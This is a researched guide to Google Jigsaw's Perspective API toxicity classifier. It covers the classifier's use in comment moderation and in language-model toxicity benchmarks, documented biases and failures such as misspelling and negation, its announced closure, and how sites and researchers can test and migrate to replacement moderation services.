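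The plug-in from Coral Project, which makes commenting software for publishers, warns writers and then rejects comments that score above a threshold, set to 0.8 by default. Unless a moderator checks the rejections, this is fully automated moderation, which Jigsaw advises against. If no score arrives within 300 milliseconds, the default limit, the plug-in skips the toxicity check, so a slow connection could let abusive comments through. A publisher that relies on the plug-in should record how often it skips the check.

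AI developers have used Perspective to sort training documents, as in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022). Jigsaw recommends thresholds of 0.9 or 0.95 for removing toxic text from a dataset, because lower thresholds are more likely to introduce bias by removing harmless text about some groups of people.

### RealToxicityPrompts and the testing of language models

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to measure how often language models produce toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity score, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic, with scores of at least 0.5.

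For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scored them all. The researchers calculated two results:

- **Expected maximum toxicity:** take the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, then average these across prompts.
- **Toxicity probability:** find the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, other prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts |
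|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |

The 50% for GPT-3 doesn't mean that half its continuations were toxic. If each continuation has a probability p of scoring 0.5 or more, the chance of at least one in 25 is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

With 25 continuations, this probability reaches 50% when p is only 2.7%. The true average p would be somewhat higher because some prompts are riskier than others. The result also depends strongly on the number of continuations. With ten instead of 25, a p of 2.7% would give 24%.

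Repeated attempts also increase the effect of Perspective's mistakes. If it wrongly gave 1% of harmless continuations a score of 0.5 or more, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 22%. The researchers' own judgements agreed with Perspective on 88% of a sample of web documents but only 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing similar models under identical conditions than for estimating how often one model is toxic.

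Gehman and colleagues also tested ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%, while further training on non-toxic documents reduced it to 23%. The second result supports filtering training data, but the researchers used Perspective scores both to select the documents and to measure the outcome. The model could therefore have learned to avoid any text that Perspective scores as highly toxic, including harmless text.

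Later developers reused the prompts with other measures. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large Google model, compared the toxicity of each continuation with that of its prompt and found that the two rose together. The paper warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 could be a serious problem for a product.

Evaluation has since broadened because people mostly give chatbots instructions instead of half-finished sentences. Developers now test whether a model helps with dangerous requests and whether it refuses harmless ones, often using another language model to judge the answers against written rules. A toxicity score is little help with either test, because a model can give dangerous help or refuse a harmless request in polite language. Some test software still offers Perspective as an option. For example, garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses, includes detectors based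 on it, although the one for attacks on an author is off by default.

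## Where toxicity scores go wrong and how to check for it

A toxicity classifier can do well on a general test and still fail badly on one kind of comment. Researchers have found such failures in Perspective since its first week. Jigsaw has changed the models several times, so the oldest results are mainly of historical interest. The checks below work on any classifier that returns scores, including one that replaces Perspective.

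### Identity words in harmless sentences

Jigsaw's early models gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to their training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

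0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

A model could therefore reduce its training errors by treating the word itself as a warning sign.

The team's repair was to add 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words. To measure the effect, they put identity terms into fixed sentence templates, half of them toxic, which produced 77,000 test sentences. They then compared the false-positive rate for each term t with the overall rate and added up the differences:

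Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The sum fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, so most of the bias remained. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages raised the sum slightly, so the choice of examples mattered more than the quantity. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective and four other services between March and August 2024. They read a sample of each service's errors and sorted them by cause. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the others. These figures are shares of each service's errors, not error rates, but they suggest that Jigsaw had made progress on this problem. Even so, "gay", "queer" and "black" were still among the words that contributed most to Perspective's false positives.

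### A worked swap test

A swap test changes only the identity word in a sentence and compares the scores. The first two sentences below come from the 2017 templates, and the scores are invented.

| Harmless sentence | "straight" | "gay" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am a ___ person, ask me anything | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| ___ people are just like everyone else | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| My brother is ___ | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
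| The library invited a ___ author | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The average gap is 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags none of the "straight" sentences and one of the four "gay" ones, so the false-positive rates are 0% and 25%. Each differs from the overall rate of 12.5% by 12.5 percentage points, so the differences add up to 25 points.

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier would flag nothing and the sum would be zero. The bias would still matter, because a mildly irritable comment could cross the threshold if it mentioned a gay author but not if it mentioned a straight one. A tester should therefore report the average gap as well as the error rates.

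A real test needs dozens of sentences and several words for each group, such as "woman", "women" and "female". It should also include hostile templates, such as "I hate all ___ people", to show which groups the classifier fails to protect from abuse. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective tended to give real posts lower scores when they named Asian or Latin American people than when they named the majority group. Jigsaw's templates have been public for years, so a developer may have trained a model on them. Swapping group words in a site's own comments is a harder test, but someone has to check that each new sentence makes sense and has an equivalent meaning.

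Comparing each group's AUC can miss the bias. Dixon and colleagues give an invented example in which a model has an AUC of 0.93 on comments about tall people and also on comments about short people. It ranks comments well within each group but gives all comments about short people higher scores. When they pooled these comments with a third group's, the AUC fell to 0.79, because many harmless comments about short people scored higher than toxic comments about others. Their solution, pinned AUC, is calculated on one group's comments mixed with an equal number from the whole collection. Jigsaw later published a paper on the limits of this measure. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a broader set of measures that don't need a threshold and tested them on real comments labelled for the identities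 mentioned.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 0.95. They found that features of the dialect were associated with offensive labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, and that models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a second 2019 study that found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

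Raters who don't know a dialect may judge a word by what it means in their own speech. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were less likely to call it offensive. Giving raters this information can improve new training data, but a newspaper can't use it to fix a classifier that has already been trained.

Reclaimed slurs cause a similar problem. Members of a group may use them affectionately, but most uses in the classifier's training data are abusive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also describes a 2021 study in which many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than white nationalists'. In the 2024 audit, slurs accounted for 23% of Perspective's false positives and dialect for 5%.

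A tester can check for dialect bias by comparing how often a classifier flags harmless comments in each dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) drew 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English from a public collection, keeping only those that a language model had assigned to one group with more than 80% confidence. The two sets may differ in subject and tone, so a gap in average scores doesn't prove bias. People who know the dialects should first pick out the harmless tweets. If the classifier then flags 30 of 500 harmless tweets in one dialect and 15 of 500 in the other, the rates are 6% and 3%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

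### Misspelling and negation

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of nine abusive phrases from Perspective's demonstration website, run on 24 February 2017, the day after the launch. Small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the insults reduced the scores to the level of harmless phrases. Adding "not" had too little effect, and all nine negated phrases still scored 65% or above. For example, "You're an idiot", at the end of a comment about climate change, scored 84%, and "you're not an idiot" scored 73%.

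They considered three repairs. A spelling checker could restore altered insults but might create new false alarms. Training on altered words would help with familiar variants, though nobody could list them all. A site could also temporarily block people whose comments repeatedly fail the check. Jigsaw's later byte-based model should cope better with unusual spellings. In the 2024 audit's sample of hate speech that Perspective missed, spelling caused only 2% of the misses. However, the audit didn't use text altered to evade the classifier, so that figure may understate the risk.

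Negation has been harder to fix. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) put "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments, and Perspective rated only 0.3% of the results as non-toxic. They then tried a wrapper that replaces a negated insult's score, s, with 1 − s and averages the scores for the parts of the comment, weighted by length. The best versions rated 82% to 87% of the comments as non-toxic.

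These results are less impressive than they look. Some comments were still abusive after the change, so calling them non-toxic was sometimes wrong. Averaging by length can also hide insults. In a 40-word comment, three words scoring 0.9 and 37 words scoring 0.05 would average only 0.11. The tests may also be several years older than the paper, whose web references date from April 2022.

A site can test negation by comparing the scores of pairs such as "The librarians are idiots" and "The librarians are not idiots". To test altered spellings, it can collect examples from insults its moderators have removed and compare their scores with those of the same insults spelled normally.

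### Hostility in polite words

Hate speech can contain no insults or slurs. For example, one sentence in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written test collection, ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on 7,800 ToxiGen sentences, half of them hateful. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the others. It missed only 20.9% on Civil Comments, a collection of longer and more openly abusive news comments.

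Words such as "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" helped lower the scores of hateful sentences. Perspective's results also varied by target group, with a pinned AUC on ToxiGen of 0.90 for women but only 0.73 for LGBTQIA+ people and 0.72 for Latin Americans.

A lower threshold may catch some of the missed cases. Perspective's AUC on the whole ToxiGen test was 0.83, so it often scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones even when both fell below the threshold. It also had few false positives, which left room to lower the threshold. The tradeoff was worse on a collection of real posts with implied stereotypes, where Perspective missed 55% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 22% of the others.

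Sometimes no threshold is good enough. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a study of uncivil tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's best F1 score was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Political incivility is broader than toxicity as Jigsaw defines it, so the score is low partly because the study used Perspective to detect something it wasn't designed to detect.

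A newspaper can test whether toxicity scores detect polite hostility by scoring 100 comments that moderators removed for it and 100 acceptable comments on the same subjects. If the two sets have similar scores, lowering the threshold will mostly add false positives, and the newspaper will need reader reports or another kind of classifier to find the hostile comments.

### Uneven scores across languages

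*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that Perspective gave German text unusually high scores. German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines had a median score of 0.132, while machine translations of them into English had a median of 0.012. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many in German as in English.

The translation software might have softened the insults, so the researchers repeated the test with Italian. Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations, but higher when translated into German. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones. More than 10% of the German results shared the same few exact scores, which suggests a fault in the model. The researchers ruled out letters such as "ä" and "ü" as the cause, but couldn't find the actual cause without access to the model's internals.

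The scores were collected in 2022 and 2023, so the gap may have changed since. The error can also go the other way, with non-English text scoring too low. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a 2021 test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

An AUC measured only on German comments could be high despite this bias, because AUC depends on the order of the scores, not their level. A site with several languages should score the same comments in each language, have a bilingual reader check the translations, and then set a separate threshold for each language using comments originally written in it. Subtracting a fixed amount from every German score wouldn't correct the bias, because the gap was larger for tweets with higher scores.

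### How raters' disagreement becomes a score

Perspective's training target for a comment is the share of raters who called it toxic, so the mix of raters affects the result. Suppose 10% of gay readers and 70% of other readers would call a joke containing a reclaimed slur toxic. If a is the share of gay raters, the expected target is

0.10a + 0.70(1 − a)

With 5% gay raters this is 0.67, and with 50% it is 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 would give opposite results, even though no rater had changed their mind.

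Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Jigsaw and Google tested for such differences in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They recruited three groups of US raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people and people who were neither. All three groups rated the same comments, many of which mentioned these identities. The raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on their ratings of identity-related comments. Raters first had to pass a test on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, which may have made the groups' ratings more alike.

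Toxicity ratings also vary with the rater's beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, and 173 people to rate a larger set of 571. Among the 641, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist (a correlation of −0.57). More conservative raters tended to find African American English more toxic. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racism scale. This doesn't prove that Jigsaw's raters held those beliefs, since a model that misses polite racism would produce the same pattern.

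Outsiders can't settle the question because, as *Bye Bye Perspective API* notes, Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were. The published definition also covers only comments that are both rude and likely to drive someone away, but the instructions let raters apply the label if only one of these was true.

A site can check its own standard by having at least two groups of readers rate the same few hundred comments and comparing each group's ratings with the toxicity scores. Language models may eventually make this cheaper. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tests models that rate comments from a given group's point of view, such as a non-binary person's. A site would still need to compare the models' ratings with those of real members of that group, because the models may only reproduce stereotypes.

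### Silent updates and long comments

Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without giving the new model a version number. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reports that when researchers rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The update also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although the models' answers were the same. A site can catch such changes by rescoring a fixed set of a few hundred comments every month.

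The same paper cites a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment. To test for a limit like this, a developer can score a long comment with an insult at the beginning, then move the insult to the end and score it again. Splitting long comments into parts and using the highest score avoids the problem, but makes false flags more likely for those comments.

### When language models learn to get low scores

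Errors in a toxicity classifier can spread to language models if developers use its scores to choose training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web pages, then trained others only on pages with low Perspective scores. The strictest filter, with a cutoff of 0.05, kept 22% of the pages. They also tried an output filter that used a separate classifier to choose among up to four continuations. The table gives the toxicity probability from RealToxicityPrompts, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations had a high toxicity score.

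| Method | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 87% | 44% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| Filtered training data and output filter | 8% | 1% |

Human raters agreed that these methods reduced toxicity. But after the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false positives. For the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

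The high share of false positives is expected, because precision falls as toxic outputs become rarer. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are toxic, a classifier that catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others makes 800 correct flags and 90 wrong ones. If only 20 are toxic, it makes 16 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones. At that point, trying to lower the score further would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier misjudges.

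Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about or by minority groups. It had predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found similar declines, and found that the detoxified models also wrote worse continuations of text in African American English.

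Perspective's scores would have been misleading about the remaining problem. With the strictest training filter, 22% of prompts in African American English led to at least one continuation with a high toxicity score, compared with 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference between the two, though they judged only 100 samples of each.

A developer who filters training data should measure how well the model predicts text about different groups and in different dialects, before and after filtering. People should read a random sample of outputs as well as the highest-scoring ones, because the highest-scoring ones won't include the polite hostility that the classifier misses.

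## Replacing Perspective API when it closes

Perspective will run until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and for higher usage limits in February, and it won't help users move to another service. Jigsaw says in its closure notice that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate toxicity tool and that it wants to work on other problems.

### Who has to act

Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that Perspective API has more than 1,000 partners and is used almost two billion times a day, up from 500 million in 2021. Perspective helped one partner, The New York Times, triple the number of articles open to comments. A publisher that loses Perspective without replacing it may have to close comments on some articles again.

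Some administrators may not know that their sites depend on Perspective. For example, n8n's *Discourse and Google Perspective integration* lets people connect a forum to Perspective inside a general automation tool, where a later administrator could easily overlook the connection. Toxicity checks may also stop without warning. Coral's plug-in skips the check when no score arrives in time, so after the closure it could let every comment through unchecked.

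A newspaper can judge a new classifier against its moderators' decisions, but a researcher who wants to add a model to an old benchmark needs the old classifier. *Bye Bye Perspective API* found 241 papers that use or study the tool. 83 tested it as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used Perspective to score seven language models' output as recently as January. From 2027, researchers won't be able to score another model with Perspective to compare it with those seven.

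### How silent updates changed published results

Old and new Perspective scores were hard to compare even while the service was running. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts in the 2020 dataset RealToxicityPrompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%, the figure mentioned earlier.

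Many of the new scores were better. The score for a harmless sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. But if a researcher compares this year's scores with those in an older paper, a better classifier can make a language model look as if it has improved.

This happened with UDDIA, a method for making a model's output less toxic. Its developers took the scores for other methods from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text from all the methods together, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it compared less well with the other methods than the published figures had suggested.

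They also rescored the saved output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was less than six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its result stayed at 10.1%. The ranks were unreliable even before the rescoring, because the scores were so close together that small changes reordered the list.

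Pozzobon and colleagues could find these errors only because Perspective was still available to rescore everything at once. After it closes, researchers will have to rely on whatever scores someone saved.

### The case for a tool that researchers control

*Bye Bye Perspective API* argues that a research field should own and govern its measuring tools instead of relying on a company's. It draws on problems covered earlier: researchers used Perspective to measure things it wasn't built for, couldn't trace its biases without its training records, and sometimes used its scores both to train a model and to evaluate it.

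The paper proposes ten requirements for a successor, including citable versions, a stated definition of what the tool measures, separate results for each language, open training data, and funding from several institutions. According to the paper, no existing classifier has both proper versions and a well-defined measure, but this assessment is based on documentation rather than tests of the alternatives.

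Independence alone wouldn't have prevented the comparison errors, because a university would also need to retrain its classifier as slang changes. Jigsaw could have fixed much of the problem by numbering its models and keeping the old ones available. The closure is a stronger argument for outside control, because version numbers are no use once the models are gone. Meta set a precedent for a handover in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons.

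*Bye Bye Perspective API* asks Jigsaw to release its models for each language, its instructions to raters and its remaining score data. It says this should cost very little, but does not estimate the cost of maintaining a successor. It also acknowledges that Perspective outperformed academic models on real-world hate speech, and that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about them.

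The paper's public archive contains Perspective scores, collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026, for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Each record has six attribute scores, the language and the time of the request, but not the text, which users must get from the original dataset. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but it has no scores for anything written later.

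### Moving to a new classifier

A site can prepare for the change in seven steps, the first three of which it should finish before 31 December.

1. Find every use of Perspective. Search the site's own code, plug-ins and automation tools, and write down each threshold. Discourse's plug-in, for instance, has one for warning writers and another for flagging posts. Decide what should happen to a comment when no score arrives.

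2. Label a random sample of recent comments. Moderators should apply the site's own rules without seeing the scores. If about 5% of comments are abusive, a sample of 2,000 will contain about 100 abusive ones. Label extra comments in less common languages, but keep them out of the overall error rates.

3. Save Perspective's scores for that sample, then for as much other text as time allows. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the free limit as one request a second, or 86,400 a day. Keep the full response, the date, the request settings and a way to identify the text. Discourse's plug-in can score existing posts and store the results, but it stops checking new posts while it does so.

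4. Run the new classifier on the same comments. Read the ones on which it and Perspective disagree, and compare both with the moderators' labels.

5. Choose a new threshold that gives an acceptable error rate on the labelled sample. Check it on fresh comments, because a threshold chosen to fit one sample usually does slightly worse on the next.

6. Let the new classifier score live comments for a week without acting on them. Check the number of flags, the delay and the cost, then switch over.

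7. Continue the monthly rescoring of a fixed control set with the new classifier, and repeat the threshold test if the scores change. A researcher should rescore the control set whenever a new model joins a benchmark and, if the scores have changed, rescore all the earlier models too.

The full response matters in the third step because Perspective returns more than one kind of score. RealToxicityPrompts used the score for the whole text, while HELM used the score for the text's first section, so their results weren't directly comparable even when the classifier was the same.

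In the fourth step, agreement with Perspective is a poor substitute for accuracy. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) found that Perspective and ToxicBert, an open classifier, agreed on 96.1% of their decisions about chatbot output. But measured against three of the researchers' own judgments of a sample, Perspective's precision was only 53% and its recall 64%. A replacement that copied Perspective perfectly would copy those errors. High agreement can also mean little when toxic comments are rare. If two classifiers each flag 2% of comments and never flag the same one, they still agree on 96%.

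### Why the old threshold may not work

Suppose the newspaper uses a threshold of 0.8, the default in Coral's commenting software. Its moderators label 2,000 random comments and find 100 abusive and 1,900 acceptable. The invented counts below illustrate what can happen if the newspaper changes the classifier but keeps the same threshold.

| | Perspective at 0.8 | New classifier at 0.8 | New classifier at 0.92 |
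|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive and flagged | 60 | 80 | 66 |
| Acceptable but flagged | 38 | 116 | 38 |
| All flags | 98 | 196 | 104 |
| False-positive rate | 2.0% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Precision | 61% | 41% | 63% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the new classifier flags twice as many comments. On a site with 11,000 comments a day, that would mean 1,078 flags instead of 539. At half a minute each, moderators would need about nine hours a day to check them instead of four and a half. In an older version of Coral's software, the same threshold also triggered a warning to the writer, so more people who had done nothing wrong would be asked to reconsider their comments.

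At a threshold of 0.92, the new classifier has the same false-positive rate as Perspective and catches six more abusive comments, but its scores are on a different scale. Jigsaw trained Perspective to predict the share of raters who would call a comment toxic, and another developer may have trained its classifier to predict something else. With a different replacement, keeping the threshold at 0.8 could instead halve the number of flagged comments and let more abuse through.

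The error rate to match depends on what happens to flagged comments. If the software rejects them automatically, the newspaper should keep the false-positive rate at or below the old one. If moderators read every flagged comment, the newspaper could instead match the old number of flags, or accept more to catch more abuse. The sample also limits how exact the match can be. With 38 false flags among 1,900 acceptable comments, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 1.4% to 2.7%.

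A compatible replacement saves programming but still needs this test. ExtraLenses' *Perspective API shuts down December 31, 2026* advertises software that accepts the same requests as Perspective, from $500 a year per site. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* promises the same categories through OpenAI's free service, although OpenAI has no general toxicity category. With either replacement, the old code might run perfectly but the old threshold might give very different results.

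### Checking each language and group

A threshold can match well overall and still work badly in one language. Suppose that 1,800 of the 1,900 acceptable comments are in English and 100 are in German. If 27 of the 38 false flags at 0.92 were on English comments and 11 were on German ones, the false-flag rates would be 1.5% and 11%. The confidence interval for German would be about 6% to 19%, which is enough to show a problem, but the newspaper should label more German comments before choosing a separate threshold.

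Text from different groups of writers needs the same check. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested Perspective and eight possible successors on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community labelled each post, and about 59% counted as reclaimed. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs and was lowest for the slur against Black people. WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged every reclaimed post.

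Part of this disagreement was unavoidable because the raters assumed that each author belonged to the group, which a classifier can't know from the text alone. WildGuard was built to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts, and newer models may do better than those in the audit. Still, the systems differed so much that a site could change how it treats these writers just by changing supplier.

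Written instructions help only sometimes. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 score for recognising such language rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more likely to miss real abuse. Adding definitions to the prompts for two other models, Llama 3 and WildChat, worsened their results. A site should therefore test a new prompt as carefully as a new classifier.

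### Open classifiers, language models and hosted services

Users can replace Perspective API with a small open classifier, a language model that rates comments according to a prompt, or a hosted moderation service. These options differ in whether a user can repeat an old measurement, what each comment costs to rate, and who controls the rules.

| Replacement | Repeating old results | Cost | Control |
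|---|---|---|---|
| Open classifier | Possible with saved weights and software | Computers and staff, no fee per comment | Can be retrained, but starts with its developer's definition |
| Open-weight language model | Possible with saved weights, prompt and settings | More computation per comment | Rules can be changed in the prompt |
| Hosted language model | Depends on the provider keeping the version | Usually a fee for each use | Rules can be changed, but not the model |
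| Hosted moderation service | Depends on the provider keeping the version | Free or a fee for each use | Often limited to fixed categories and the user's thresholds |

Open classifiers are the easiest to preserve, but they can have the same faults as Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used one, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's intent.

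*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used a language model instead of Perspective to study posts about US immigration because language models can rate severity directly. The researchers had models rate toxicity from 1 to 5. The correlation with human ratings was 0.77 for a small OpenAI model and 0.72 for an open Gemma model. They chose Gemma because OpenAI's model cost nearly ten times as much. That was a reasonable saving for a large study, but correlation doesn't show whether a threshold for flagging posts is right. A model that rated every post one point too high would have the same correlation and flag far more posts.

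Replacing Perspective with a language model avoids version changes only if users can keep using the same version of the model. *TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for language models, uses a language model as judge because Perspective could change between versions. A hosted model can change too, and so can the judge's prompt. OpenAI's free moderation service can also change when developers call it as `omni-moderation-latest`, because that name can point to a new model at any time.

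For research that others will need to repeat, an open-weight model with a published prompt and settings is the best choice. A newspaper has less need to reproduce an old score exactly, so a hosted service can be a sensible choice if the newspaper keeps its labelled comments and can switch services again.

### What forum operators have done

On 12 January 2026, Discourse staff were already advising forums to switch to language models. They have since contacted customers who used the Perspective plug-in and directed them to Workflows, a visual tool for building automatic rules. In Workflows, a "Decision model" can replace the toxicity check. Staff describe these models as very cheap and included in every hosting tier, but Discourse's guide lists Workflows as available on the Business and Enterprise plans, so a forum on a cheaper plan should check what it can use. Workflows saves earlier versions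 of each rule and logs its decisions, which helps an administrator trace a sudden rise in flags.

The cost of general language models may lead forums to check fewer posts. Discourse warns that calling them can be expensive and suggests running them on small subsets of posts. In a test for one customer, it classified only users' first topics. This works well for catching spam from new accounts, but it would miss abuse from established members, which Perspective could score for free.

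Results have also varied. One forum owner complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community, and a staff member recommended a current version instead. Other operators care where comments are sent. Communiteq's *Using an EU-based LLM for AI-Powered Content Moderation in Discourse* explains how to connect a forum to Mistral's models, which run on servers in the EU, so that posts don't have to go to the United States.

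## Choosing a text moderation service

A site that loses Perspective on 31 December can send its comments to a hosted moderation service or run a guard model with its own rules. The main hosted services are Google Cloud's text moderation method, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. All four remain available, and their documentation contains no closure notice.

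| | Google Cloud | OpenAI | Azure | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 16, including topics such as politics | 13 harms | 4 harms | 5 harms |
| Score | Confidence, 0 to 1 | Confidence, 0 to 1 | Severity, 0 to 7 | Four confidence levels, or strength of match from 0 to 1 |
| Languages | 9 fully, 5 partly | No list in its guide | 8 trained and tested | 3 or about 80, depending on the tier |
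| Length limit | None stated in its guide | None stated in its guide | 10,000 characters | None stated in its guide |
| Price | 50,000 free units of 100 characters a month, then paid | Free within rate limits | 5,000 free records a month, then about $0.38 per 1,000 | $0.07 or $0.15 per 1,000 units of up to 1,000 characters |
| Latest sign of activity | No release note since August 2023 | Dated model from September 2024 | Now part of Microsoft Foundry | New interface in June 2026 |

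### Google Cloud's text moderation

Six of Google's 16 categories describe abusive or explicit content: toxic, derogatory, violent, sexual, insult and profanity. The other ten are mostly subjects:

- death, harm and tragedy
- firearms and weapons
- public safety
- health
- religion and belief
- illicit drugs
- war and conflict
- finance
- politics
- legal

Google Cloud's *Moderate text* defines politics broadly enough to cover any discussion of public policy, so the library comment would count as political. If a newspaper held every comment that scored high in any category, it would hold much of the debate about the closure. It should set thresholds only for the kinds of content it bans.

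The "toxic" category is the closest match to Perspective's main attribute, but its definition leaves out the part about making someone leave a discussion.

Google Cloud's scores, like Perspective's, measure likelihood, not severity. Google Cloud gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence might score higher even though the second is more violent. A newspaper that wants moderators to see the most dangerous threats first can't rely on sorting by this score.

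The service fully supports English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Support for Dutch, Russian, Hindi, Indonesian and Arabic is limited. Czech, which Perspective covers, isn't on the list.

Google Cloud counts text in units of 100 characters, including spaces, and rounds each request up, according to its *Cloud Natural Language pricing* page. A 300-character comment uses three units, so a site with 11,000 such comments a day would use up the free monthly allowance in a day and a half. After that, the listed rates are $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25, depending on volume, under the heading "Price per 100-character unit". Taken literally, the $5.00 rate would mean $15 for one comment. The rates presumably cover many units, but a buyer should get a written quote.

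The latest entry in Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* is from 28 August 2023, when Google previewed a second version of the interface that included text moderation. The notes list no shutdown, but three years without an entry is a reason to keep a replacement in mind.

### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

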